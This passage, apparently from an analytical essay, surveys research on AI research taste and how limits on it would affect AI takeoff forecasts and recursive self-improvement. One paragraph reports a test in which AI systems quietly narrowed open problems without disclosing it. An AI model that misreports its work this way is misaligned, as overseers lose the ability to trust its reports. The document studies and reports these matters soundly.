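This comparison would give no credit to a model that chose a better problem than anyone in the field. Zhong and colleagues recognised this and asked eleven reviewers to score 96 proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which were which. On a 100-point scale, the proposals scored 11 points lower than the papers overall, whether or not they had a human match. But the gap in expected success was 26 points for proposals without a match and 15 for those with one. Zhong and colleagues infer that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions, not overlooked opportunities.

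That is plausible for current models, but the evidence is limited. Reviewers judged the proposals to be AI-generated in 86% of reviews, so the test was only partly blind. Nobody carried out the proposals, and the study of the ideation–execution gap found that ratings made before execution can be systematically biased.

The ratings of individual models are clearer evidence against using matches as a reward. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas and received the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the models with the fewest matches but received 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. These averages are rough because there were only about 16 proposals per model, but the 24-point difference between the two models is large.

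Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, asked instead how likely a model is to think of a particular idea. That probability is far too small to estimate by sampling, so they measured how much help the model needs. The model asks multiple-choice questions about the idea in a paper it hasn't seen, and gives each possible answer a probability. A second model, which knows the idea, picks the answers. An answer with probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so one with a probability of 30% costs 1.74 bits. If the total cost is K, the first model had a probability of at least

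2^(−K)

of reaching the idea unaided, because it could have drawn the same answers at random.

The test used 87 deep learning papers that had topped Hugging Face's daily list between May and September 2026. Fable 5.1 had the lowest median, 69.9 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 10²¹. Combining three models reduced the median to 55.8 bits. General post-training also helped. On a separate set of papers, the median was 100.6 bits for GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, and 53.4 bits for its successor, which had the same pretraining.

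On the 74 papers whose central idea Claude Opus 5 recovered, it needed an average of 57 bits to reach the right direction and another 15 to reach the defining mechanism. About 12 of the 57 bits came from choosing from a fixed list of fields in which every option had the same probability, so those bits don't measure the model's judgment of which fields are promising.

A model's own ideas can also be good even when a particular idea takes many bits to specify. If a model chose uniformly at random among 2⁵⁰ equally good ideas, each would take 50 bits to specify, yet everything it proposed would be good. Wen and colleagues make the same point and add that their test doesn't directly measure a model's ability to identify which ideas work.

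A developer could reward the model for lower prediction loss, and this reward would be much less sparse than one for exact matches. But it would train the model to predict what people will do next. A model that noticed a flaw in a popular direction and therefore gave it a low probability would lose reward.

### Asking which question people prefer

Asking judges which proposal they prefer avoids the need for a match. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) does this for political science with a test called SnyderBench. Nineteen models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, each read summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist, and then wrote 15 proposals for causal studies of American politics. Doctoral candidates and language models compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which were which. They judged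 which design would answer its question more convincingly, and which proposal would teach them more about an important question.

The designs improved much more than the questions did. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but nearly all the frontier models released since January 2026 have won more often than they lost. The best of them, OpenAI's Astra 6.2, had a win rate of 93%, according to *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*, a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026). On questions, no OpenAI model in the same report won more than half of its comparisons, and only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was clearly better than Snyder.

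The comparison is demanding, because Snyder's papers were the successes of a long career and nobody had picked out the models' best proposals. A more basic problem is that the human graders didn't agree consistently about which questions were better. Suppose a grader recognises the better question only 55% of the time. A model that had the better question in 93% of pairs would then win just

0.93 × 0.55 + 0.07 × 0.45 = 54%

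of its comparisons. The low win rates could therefore mean that the models' questions hardly improved, or that the graders couldn't tell.

Hall and Myers suggest that people may value a research question partly because a person came up with it. That is hard to reconcile with blind grading, unless the style of the proposals revealed their source. Alternatively, the graders may differ in what they value, in which case there is no single ranking of questions for a model to learn. A model can still beat Snyder by this standard, as the results for designs show, but only in ways that the graders recognise.

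### After someone supplies the question

After settling on a good research question, a researcher still has to choose which smaller problems to work on. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied these choices using two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. One was about the persona question described above, and the other was about how a model that makes predictions from tables could detect that new data differ from the data it started with. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 received the question, six days, GPUs and $3,000 to spend on running the model. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation.

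The agents did all the engineering, but the authors scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The authors found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small datasets, often artificial or hand-picked, and dropped them when the tests failed. They began with their most ambitious ideas, so they dropped those first. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could work. Steinhardt warns against this mistake of ruling out a whole approach after testing a tiny part of it.

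The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as Kirgis and colleagues. The agents' reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of review, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This suggests that models may be better at judging research than at doing it, in which case an AI reviewer could provide a reward. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

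Repeating the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced most of the same failures. But two papers are a small sample. The authors knew an AI had written the work and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team were already known to doubt that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Still, drawing a sweeping conclusion from a few weak tests is poor judgment whatever approach a researcher prefers, so the rejections are better evidence of a lack of taste than a low matching score is.

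Agents can also replace a problem with an easier one. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, describes a Carnegie Mellon test in which nine AI systems worked on 15 open problems set by scientists from US national laboratories. In 21 of the 135 resulting papers, the system had narrowed the task without disclosing the change. A reward for finishing a project would encourage this unless there was a separate check that the problem had stayed the same.

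In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect fast progress where success is easy to verify, such as making existing systems more efficient. They doubt that this will lead to broad self-improvement, but they call their findings tentative and plan to test newer models.

### Rewards for curiosity

Another possibility is to reward a model for what it learns, whatever the subject. The simplest version is learning progress:

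reward = prediction error before studying a problem − prediction error afterwards

Suppose a model predicts experiment results in three areas, with an average error of 0.60 in each. After ten experiments per area, the errors are 0.55, 0.20 and 0.60. If the reward is learning progress, measured as the drop in error, the rewards are 0.05, 0.40 and 0. The third area may be pure noise. A reward for surprising results would keep sending the model back there because noise never becomes predictable, but a reward for learning progress would not.

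Learning progress fails as a reward because many learnable things are worthless. A model could remove every word beginning with A from its training text and measure the loss, then do the same for B, and continue through every pair of letters. Each experiment might teach it something, and it would never run out of them. The reward also discourages work on problems that need years of groundwork before any prediction improves.

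Compression progress rewards finding a shorter description of what the model has already observed. Wen and colleagues credit the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber with linking it to curiosity and scientific discovery. The reward is the number of bits a new theory saves in storing the observations, minus the bits needed to state the theory. Suppose 1,000 experiment results take 10 bits each, for a total of 10,000. If a theory takes 500 bits to state and reduces each result to 7 bits, the new total is 7,500 and the reward is 2,500. Finding a scaling law is rewarded because one formula replaces a long list of separate losses. Unlike an execution reward, compression progress can also reward an explanation of old results without a new experiment.

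The main weakness of rewarding explanations by how many bits they save is that common patterns count for more than important ones. Suppose a record of a million conversations marks three in which a model behaved dangerously. Storing those marks takes less than 60 bits, so the reward for a perfect explanation of when the model becomes dangerous can't exceed that. The reward for a trivial punctuation pattern that saves one bit per conversation would be nearly a million bits.

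Neither reward uses anyone's opinion of the research, so both are free of human judgment on the weak reading. But people choose which observations the model has to predict or compress, and that choice largely determines what it studies. If somebody gives the three dangerous conversations a million times the weight of the others, the explanation becomes valuable, but then a person has decided that the explanation matters.

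A developer could instead have a language model judge whether a problem is interesting. The model is given a list of problems already studied and a new candidate, and returns a reward of 1 if the candidate seems both new and worthwhile. It would probably reject the experiments with missing letters, because it has learned from human writing what people find pointless. No one rates the proposals, so the reward technically passes the weak test. But it still relies on human judgment, because the model is useful only to the extent that it reproduces human interests, including passing fashions.

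Such a judge is also easy to over-optimise. The research world model in LM2LM also learned from human writing, but new experiments exposed its mistakes. No experiment can show that a problem was less interesting than the judge rated it, so the developer would again need people to correct the judge.

Curiosity is more useful when added to a reward for a known goal. LM2LM gave no credit to an experiment that only explained why earlier attempts had failed. A bonus for making the world model's later predictions more accurate would give such an experiment some credit. If the bonus counted only predictions about changes the developer might use, the experiments with missing letters would earn very little. The bonus would then reward the policy for working on problems whose solutions don't lower the loss themselves but make it easier to find changes that do.

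## What a lasting limit on taste would do to takeoff forecasts

People may have to keep choosing research goals, and every reward signal for training the rest of research taste has weaknesses. How much these limits would slow AI progress depends on how much of the expected speed comes from taste. The AI 2027 forecasters have written down their assumptions about taste in enough detail that others can change them and recalculate.

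### AI 2027's milestones

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, starts from a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do the best human engineer's coding work faster and is cheap enough to run in many copies. It assumes that this system arrives in March 2027 and that training compute doesn't grow afterwards. It then estimates how long people alone would need to reach each further milestone, and how much AI systems would speed up the work.

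| Milestone | Median date | Speed of software progress compared with people alone | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and in many copies | July 2027 | 25 times | 19 years (2.3 to 380) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better at AI research than the best human | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) |
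| Artificial superintelligence: much better than the best human at every cognitive task | April 2028 | 2,000 times | |

The intervals are very wide, and Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the forecast relies heavily on intuition. The median dates are close together because the speed keeps rising. Ninety-five years of human work takes under five months at 250 times the normal speed and under three weeks at 2,000 times.

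If taste stopped at the level of the best human researcher, the speed would stay at 25 times the human pace. The last two steps add up to 114 years of human work, which would then take about four and a half years instead of nine months. A system with capped taste would never qualify for the last two milestones, so this only compares how long the same amount of research would take.

The step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher is mostly a matter of acquiring taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider four ways it could go:

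- The coder already has the missing skills, or nearly does, because what it learned from coding carries over (15%).
- The developer needs new training environments, but they take no more compute than those for coding (25%).
- The new environments take much more compute, for example because teams of agents have to carry out long research projects in them (30%).
- The gap is a scientific problem that requires new training methods (30%).

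Their suggestions for new environments include replicating a paper, beating the best published result and predicting an experiment's outcome before it runs. Another is to ask a model whose training data end six months ago to predict the most promising breakthroughs since then. Researchers have since trained models to predict outcomes and compared models' ideas with later papers.

Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that "it seems really hard to get ground truth for such tasks". They reply that some coding tasks have the same problem, such as writing secure, clean code that matches what a scientist intended, and that a superhuman coder must have learned those somehow. This is a fair point about the harder parts of programming, but automated tests can check much of what a program does, and research directions have no equivalent. Their fourth case covers the possibility that research is so much harder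 to evaluate than code that somebody has to invent a new method. They expect this to take people alone about five years, or one year at the superhuman coder's fivefold speed. The probabilities of the four cases add up to 100%, so they give no separate probability to a lasting limit on taste.

### Taste in the AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced this calculation with a simulation that also includes growth in compute. It separates coding from research taste, which here includes setting research directions. The basic relationship is

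research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

where throughput depends on coding labour and on compute for experiments. Lifland, who helped build the model, explains the relationship in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview. A lab with five times better taste gets five times more value from each experiment. Better coding runs into a limit, because a lab that can code anything instantly still has to wait for its experiments to run. He recalls that unlimited coding labour would speed up research about 15 times in the model, although the 90% interval for this limit runs from 2 to 201. This is why he expects taste, and not coding, to drive any very fast takeoff.

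The model measures taste in standard deviations above the median researcher. Someone at the 99.9th percentile is 3.1 standard deviations above the median and gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment, so for a researcher z standard deviations above the median,

taste = 3.7^(z/3.1)

Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by about 1.5. An AI system gains a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute doubles. Effective compute is the training compute that today's methods would need to produce an equally capable model, so it grows with better algorithms as well as more chips.

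The formula gives very large numbers beyond the human range. The AI Futures Project defines a superintelligent AI researcher as twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median. If the best human is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, this system is 9.3 above it, and its taste is 3.7³, or about 51, times the median. One critic of the model objected that nobody knows whether a researcher nine standard deviations above the median could find ideas 50 times better, since no such person has ever existed.

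Lifland replied that the model also includes an upper limit on taste, which makes growth slower than exponential in practice, and that the exponential is meant as an approximation around the human range. He also cited a survey with 12 responses, which he said to treat with great caution. In that survey, the gain per standard deviation was about the same between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. This supports the formula for human researchers, but can't support it at nine standard deviations.

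The critic also doubted that averaging the taste of a lab's researchers is realistic, because the few best ones set directions for the others. Lifland agreed that a more realistic model would have to track how much compute each person and AI system controls. He added that the model leaves out ways human and AI taste might complement each other. If they do, a lab could benefit from human judgment even after AI systems had overtaken it on average.

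If the limit on AI taste is the supply of fresh human judgment, the more important assumption is how fast that taste improves. The AI Futures Project had no direct measurements of this rate, so it looked at how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on various other metrics. That comparison includes only abilities that someone can score, which are probably also easier to train. If research taste is unusually hard to reward, it will improve more slowly than the historical rate suggests.

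### The taste-only singularity

In a taste-only singularity, AI progress keeps accelerating through improvements in research taste alone, while experimental compute and coding ability stay fixed. Better taste improves AI software, and better software produces AI systems with better taste. But ideas become harder to find, so each improvement takes more research effort.

Suppose each doubling of software efficiency gives m doublings of taste and requires β doublings of the research effort accumulated so far. Progress accelerates if m is greater than β. Under the model's equations, each doubling of taste takes

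b = 2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the previous one. If m equals β, then b is 1 and the doublings take equal time. The table shows what happens for different values of b when the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Each doubling takes | First three doublings | First ten doublings | All later doublings included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 times as long as the last | 26 months | 39 months | 40 months |
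| 0.8 times as long | 29 months | 54 months | 60 months |
| 1.1 times as long | 40 months | 16 years | No limit |
| 1.2 times as long | 44 months | 26 years | No limit |

With a ratio of 0.8, each doubling takes 80% as long as the one before (12 months, then 9.6, then 7.7), so even an endless series would fit within 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months. Taste can't double forever, so the acceleration would end at whatever limit exists. With a ratio of 1.1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and progress slows. The first three doublings take a similar time in every row, so someone watching the early stages could find it hard to tell which case they were in.

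AI 2027 had a ratio of about 0.7. In the median case of the newer model, with Lifland's estimates, the ratio is 1.2, so there is no taste-only singularity. But the doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and 17% are at least as aggressive as AI 2027. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the change to a lower estimate of how quickly AI taste improves. A ratio of 1.2 means m is about 79% of β, so the doublings would start speeding up if taste responded just a quarter or so more strongly to software progress.

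Superintelligence doesn't depend on a taste-only singularity, because developers also add compute and improve coding. The median simulation still gets from full automation of coding to superintelligence in about five years. Lifland puts the probability that this takes less than three years at 60%, compared with the model's 43%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and manufacturing. But he expects full coding automation to come later than the model predicts, partly because the model implicitly assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, and a shortage of good data could slow progress. A shortage of expert judgments for training would be one example.

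### Putting measured taste into the forecast

Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he didn't expect much evidence about takeoff speeds within the next year. Jaffe and Sherburn then provided some by putting their benchmark's growth rate into the AI Futures Model. Since GPT-5.2, experimental taste on their tasks has doubled with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, whereas Kokotajlo's parameters from August 2026 imply a doubling about every 8 points.

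| Result over 10,000 simulations | Kokotajlo's parameters | With the benchmark's growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Probability of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The change is this large because Kokotajlo's parameters put the model almost exactly at the boundary, with about half the simulations on each side. If b starts at 1 and taste then responds 1.74 times as strongly (8/4.6), b falls to about 0.74.

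Jaffe and Sherburn call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". They mainly assume that each point of general capability improves taste as much at a frontier lab as on their benchmark. But their tasks run on one chip with quick and reliable scoring, while frontier research uses far larger experiments that run partly in parallel. They also assume that the recent trend continues, and that the parts of taste they didn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve at the same rate.

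The assumption about unmeasured parts matters a great deal. Suppose overall taste depends equally on skill at choosing experiments and skill at choosing problems, so that doubling either one multiplies overall taste by √2. If skill at choosing experiments doubles every 4.6 points and skill at choosing problems doesn't improve, overall taste doubles only every 9.2 points, which is slower than Kokotajlo had assumed before seeing the benchmark.

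The measurement is also uncertain, and its 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling includes Kokotajlo's figure of 8. Scores flatten within runs, which may also account for some of the recent acceleration. The benchmark is a good reason to take fast improvement in experimental taste more seriously, but it doesn't justify a probability as high as 88%.

### When human judgment is a bottleneck

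Human judgment is a bottleneck if more of it would substantially speed up research and neither extra compute nor better models can replace it. Whether it remains a bottleneck depends on how the need for judgment grows.

Suppose first that the need grows in proportion to research output, for example because a person has to approve the direction of every project. If a fraction h of the original work must stay human and AI systems do the rest s times faster, the overall speed-up is

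1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

With h at 5% and s at 100, the speed-up is about 17 times. The speed-up can't exceed 1/0.05 = 20, however large s becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. A lab could raise the limit to 40 by doubling the number of people who do the human part, but good judges of research are scarce.

If people still had to do even a small share of the work, that would rule out the later milestones of AI 2027. For a 25-fold speed-up, people could do no more than 4% of the original work, and for a 250-fold speed-up, no more than 0.4%. For a 2,000-fold speed-up, they could do at most one hour of every 2,000, or roughly one hour in a working year.

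The calculation is very different if people supply a fixed set of judgments to train a reusable reward model. Suppose experts spend 10,000 hours rating proposals. That is an hour of human time per project if the reward model then guides 10,000 projects, and under four seconds if it guides ten million. Collecting the ratings delays the start but doesn't limit the speed afterward. Gu and colleagues' reward models, each trained on one batch of 2,000 ratings, worked this way on a small scale.

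A fixed stock of human judgments is enough only while it stays relevant, and as research moves on, the policy proposes things the original raters never saw. Suppose each doubling of research speed requires 10,000 fresh judgments and the available experts can supply 2,500 a month. Each doubling must then take at least four months. If the first takes 12 months and each later one would otherwise take 0.8 times as long as the one before, the limit starts to bind at the sixth, which would have taken 3.9 months. From then on, every doubling takes four months, so progress is still extremely fast, but the doubling time stops shrinking.

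The number of fresh human judgments needed per doubling therefore matters more than whether any are needed. If that number rises, progress eventually slows, but if it falls quickly enough, people never hold up the acceleration. Gu and colleagues' experiment doesn't show which is more likely, because it didn't test how soon a policy would need a second batch of judgments.

### Three kinds of limit

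Forecasts would change in different ways depending on whether taste stopped at the human level, rose more slowly or depended on compute for experiments.

If taste stopped improving at the level of the best humans, a lab would get a large but one-off gain. In the AI Futures Model, replacing a median researcher's choices with those of someone at the 99.9th percentile multiplies the value of each experiment by 3.7, and thousands of copies could use the same judgment. After that, any further acceleration would have to come from coding and compute. The best model on Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark already reaches the experts' scores with less than half the compute, which is evidence against a cap at expert level for experimental taste.

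If taste kept improving past the human range but more slowly, the effect on a taste-only singularity could be almost the same as that of a ceiling. In the median case, if the difficulty of rewarding taste halved m, the ratio would rise from 1.2 to 2.9. If the first doubling took a year, the second would then take nearly three years and the third more than eight. A forecaster could therefore reject a fast takeoff driven by taste without believing that taste has a ceiling.

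The limit on taste could also be compute. LM2LM needed very little human judgment during training, but it needed new experiments to keep its predictions accurate, and real runs quickly become expensive as the target model grows. In that case, building data centres would help, and hiring more expert raters would make little difference. A taste-only singularity would be unlikely, since by definition it must happen without extra compute for experiments, but progress could still be fast while the supply of chips grows quickly. Lifland expects that growth to slow within a few years unless AI has automated much more of the economy by then, because investment and chip production can't keep expanding at the current rate.

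### Whether the feedback loops are strong enough

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up even when human labour, compute and other outside inputs don't grow. Automating AI research doesn't guarantee this, because ideas may get harder to find faster than AI systems get better at finding them. The paper doesn't model taste separately.

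Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per capability point × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

They again measure capability in points on the Epoch index, and they set the return to research at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third quantity is about 6.5, so the condition holds if one extra point of capability raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. They estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared is around 9% per point, based on engineers' reports of their own productivity. Multiplying 0.09 by 6.5 gives about 0.6, so on these figures the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs.

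Cunningham and colleagues stress that this is a rough calculation and that the gain has been increasing. They assume algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, but one of the estimates they list is tenfold. Using that estimate and leaving the other numbers unchanged would lower the threshold to about 7%, which is below their estimate of the current gain and would reverse the result. But they also cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Research inputs may therefore be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold.

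They say the loop could weaken if AI systems can do only some parts of research, for example because the systems lack taste. The remaining human labour would then become the bottleneck, and further gains in capability would add less. They also say uneven automation could produce a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose training requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI research makes one of them need almost no compute. Overall efficiency doubles, and then progress stalls until somebody improves the other process. They expect the largest gains where results are easy to verify, such as making a finished model run faster, and smaller ones in areas such as architecture, where ideas are harder to check. A shortage of good rewards could therefore produce a burst of fast progress followed by a slowdown.

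Jaffe and Sherburn added taste to this calculation as a second way for AI systems to speed up research. The result depends on γ, roughly the proportional increase in AI research labour from one extra capability point. If AI systems direct every experiment and no research money goes to people, progress becomes self-sustaining when γ is above about 0.21. Cunningham and colleagues put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, so most of their range is above that threshold.

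If a third of research spending still goes to people, only the upper half of that range qualifies, and none of it does once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. This is probably the clearest estimate of how a continuing need for researchers would affect a forecast. But it covers everything people are paid for, and research judgment might be only a small part of that.

### What forecasters expect

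Lifland and Kokotajlo both expect AI systems to acquire taste, and mainly disagree with other forecasters about how fast. *When Decades Become Days* describes Lifland's argument that large coding projects already require the relevant judgment, because a model has to decide how to approach the project and notice when it is pursuing the wrong idea. He expects those skills to carry over to other work. Kokotajlo guesses that by the time AI agents speed up coding 10 or 100 times, their research taste should be improving significantly too. Coding has advanced quickly enough that, in the first months of 2026, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median date for its full automation earlier.

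*When Decades Become Days* is more sceptical, arguing that developers will have to build each further skill separately if the judgment needed for coding doesn't generalise. It also argues that a lab probably can't learn everything it needs without slow feedback from the outside world. Waymo, for example, only discovered that its parked self-driving cars honked at each other all night after it had filled a car park with them. This objection is stronger for general superintelligence than for AI research, where much of the feedback comes from experiments a lab can run itself.

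Jack Clark argues in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI may not need exceptional taste to automate its own development. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a more than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement. He doesn't think AI can yet invent radically new ideas, but he points out that ideas on the scale of the transformer are rare, and that most progress comes from enlarging a system that works, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Models could do this without much creativity, though he expects slower progress than if they could also produce original insights.

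Clark's argument about automation is persuasive, but it doesn't settle how fast the automated research would go. Deciding which part to enlarge and whether a failure is worth fixing also takes taste, and mistakes cost more as the models grow. Clark could be right that AI systems will be building their successors by the end of 2028, and Lifland's median case could also be right. Better taste alone isn't enough to make each round of progress faster than the last.
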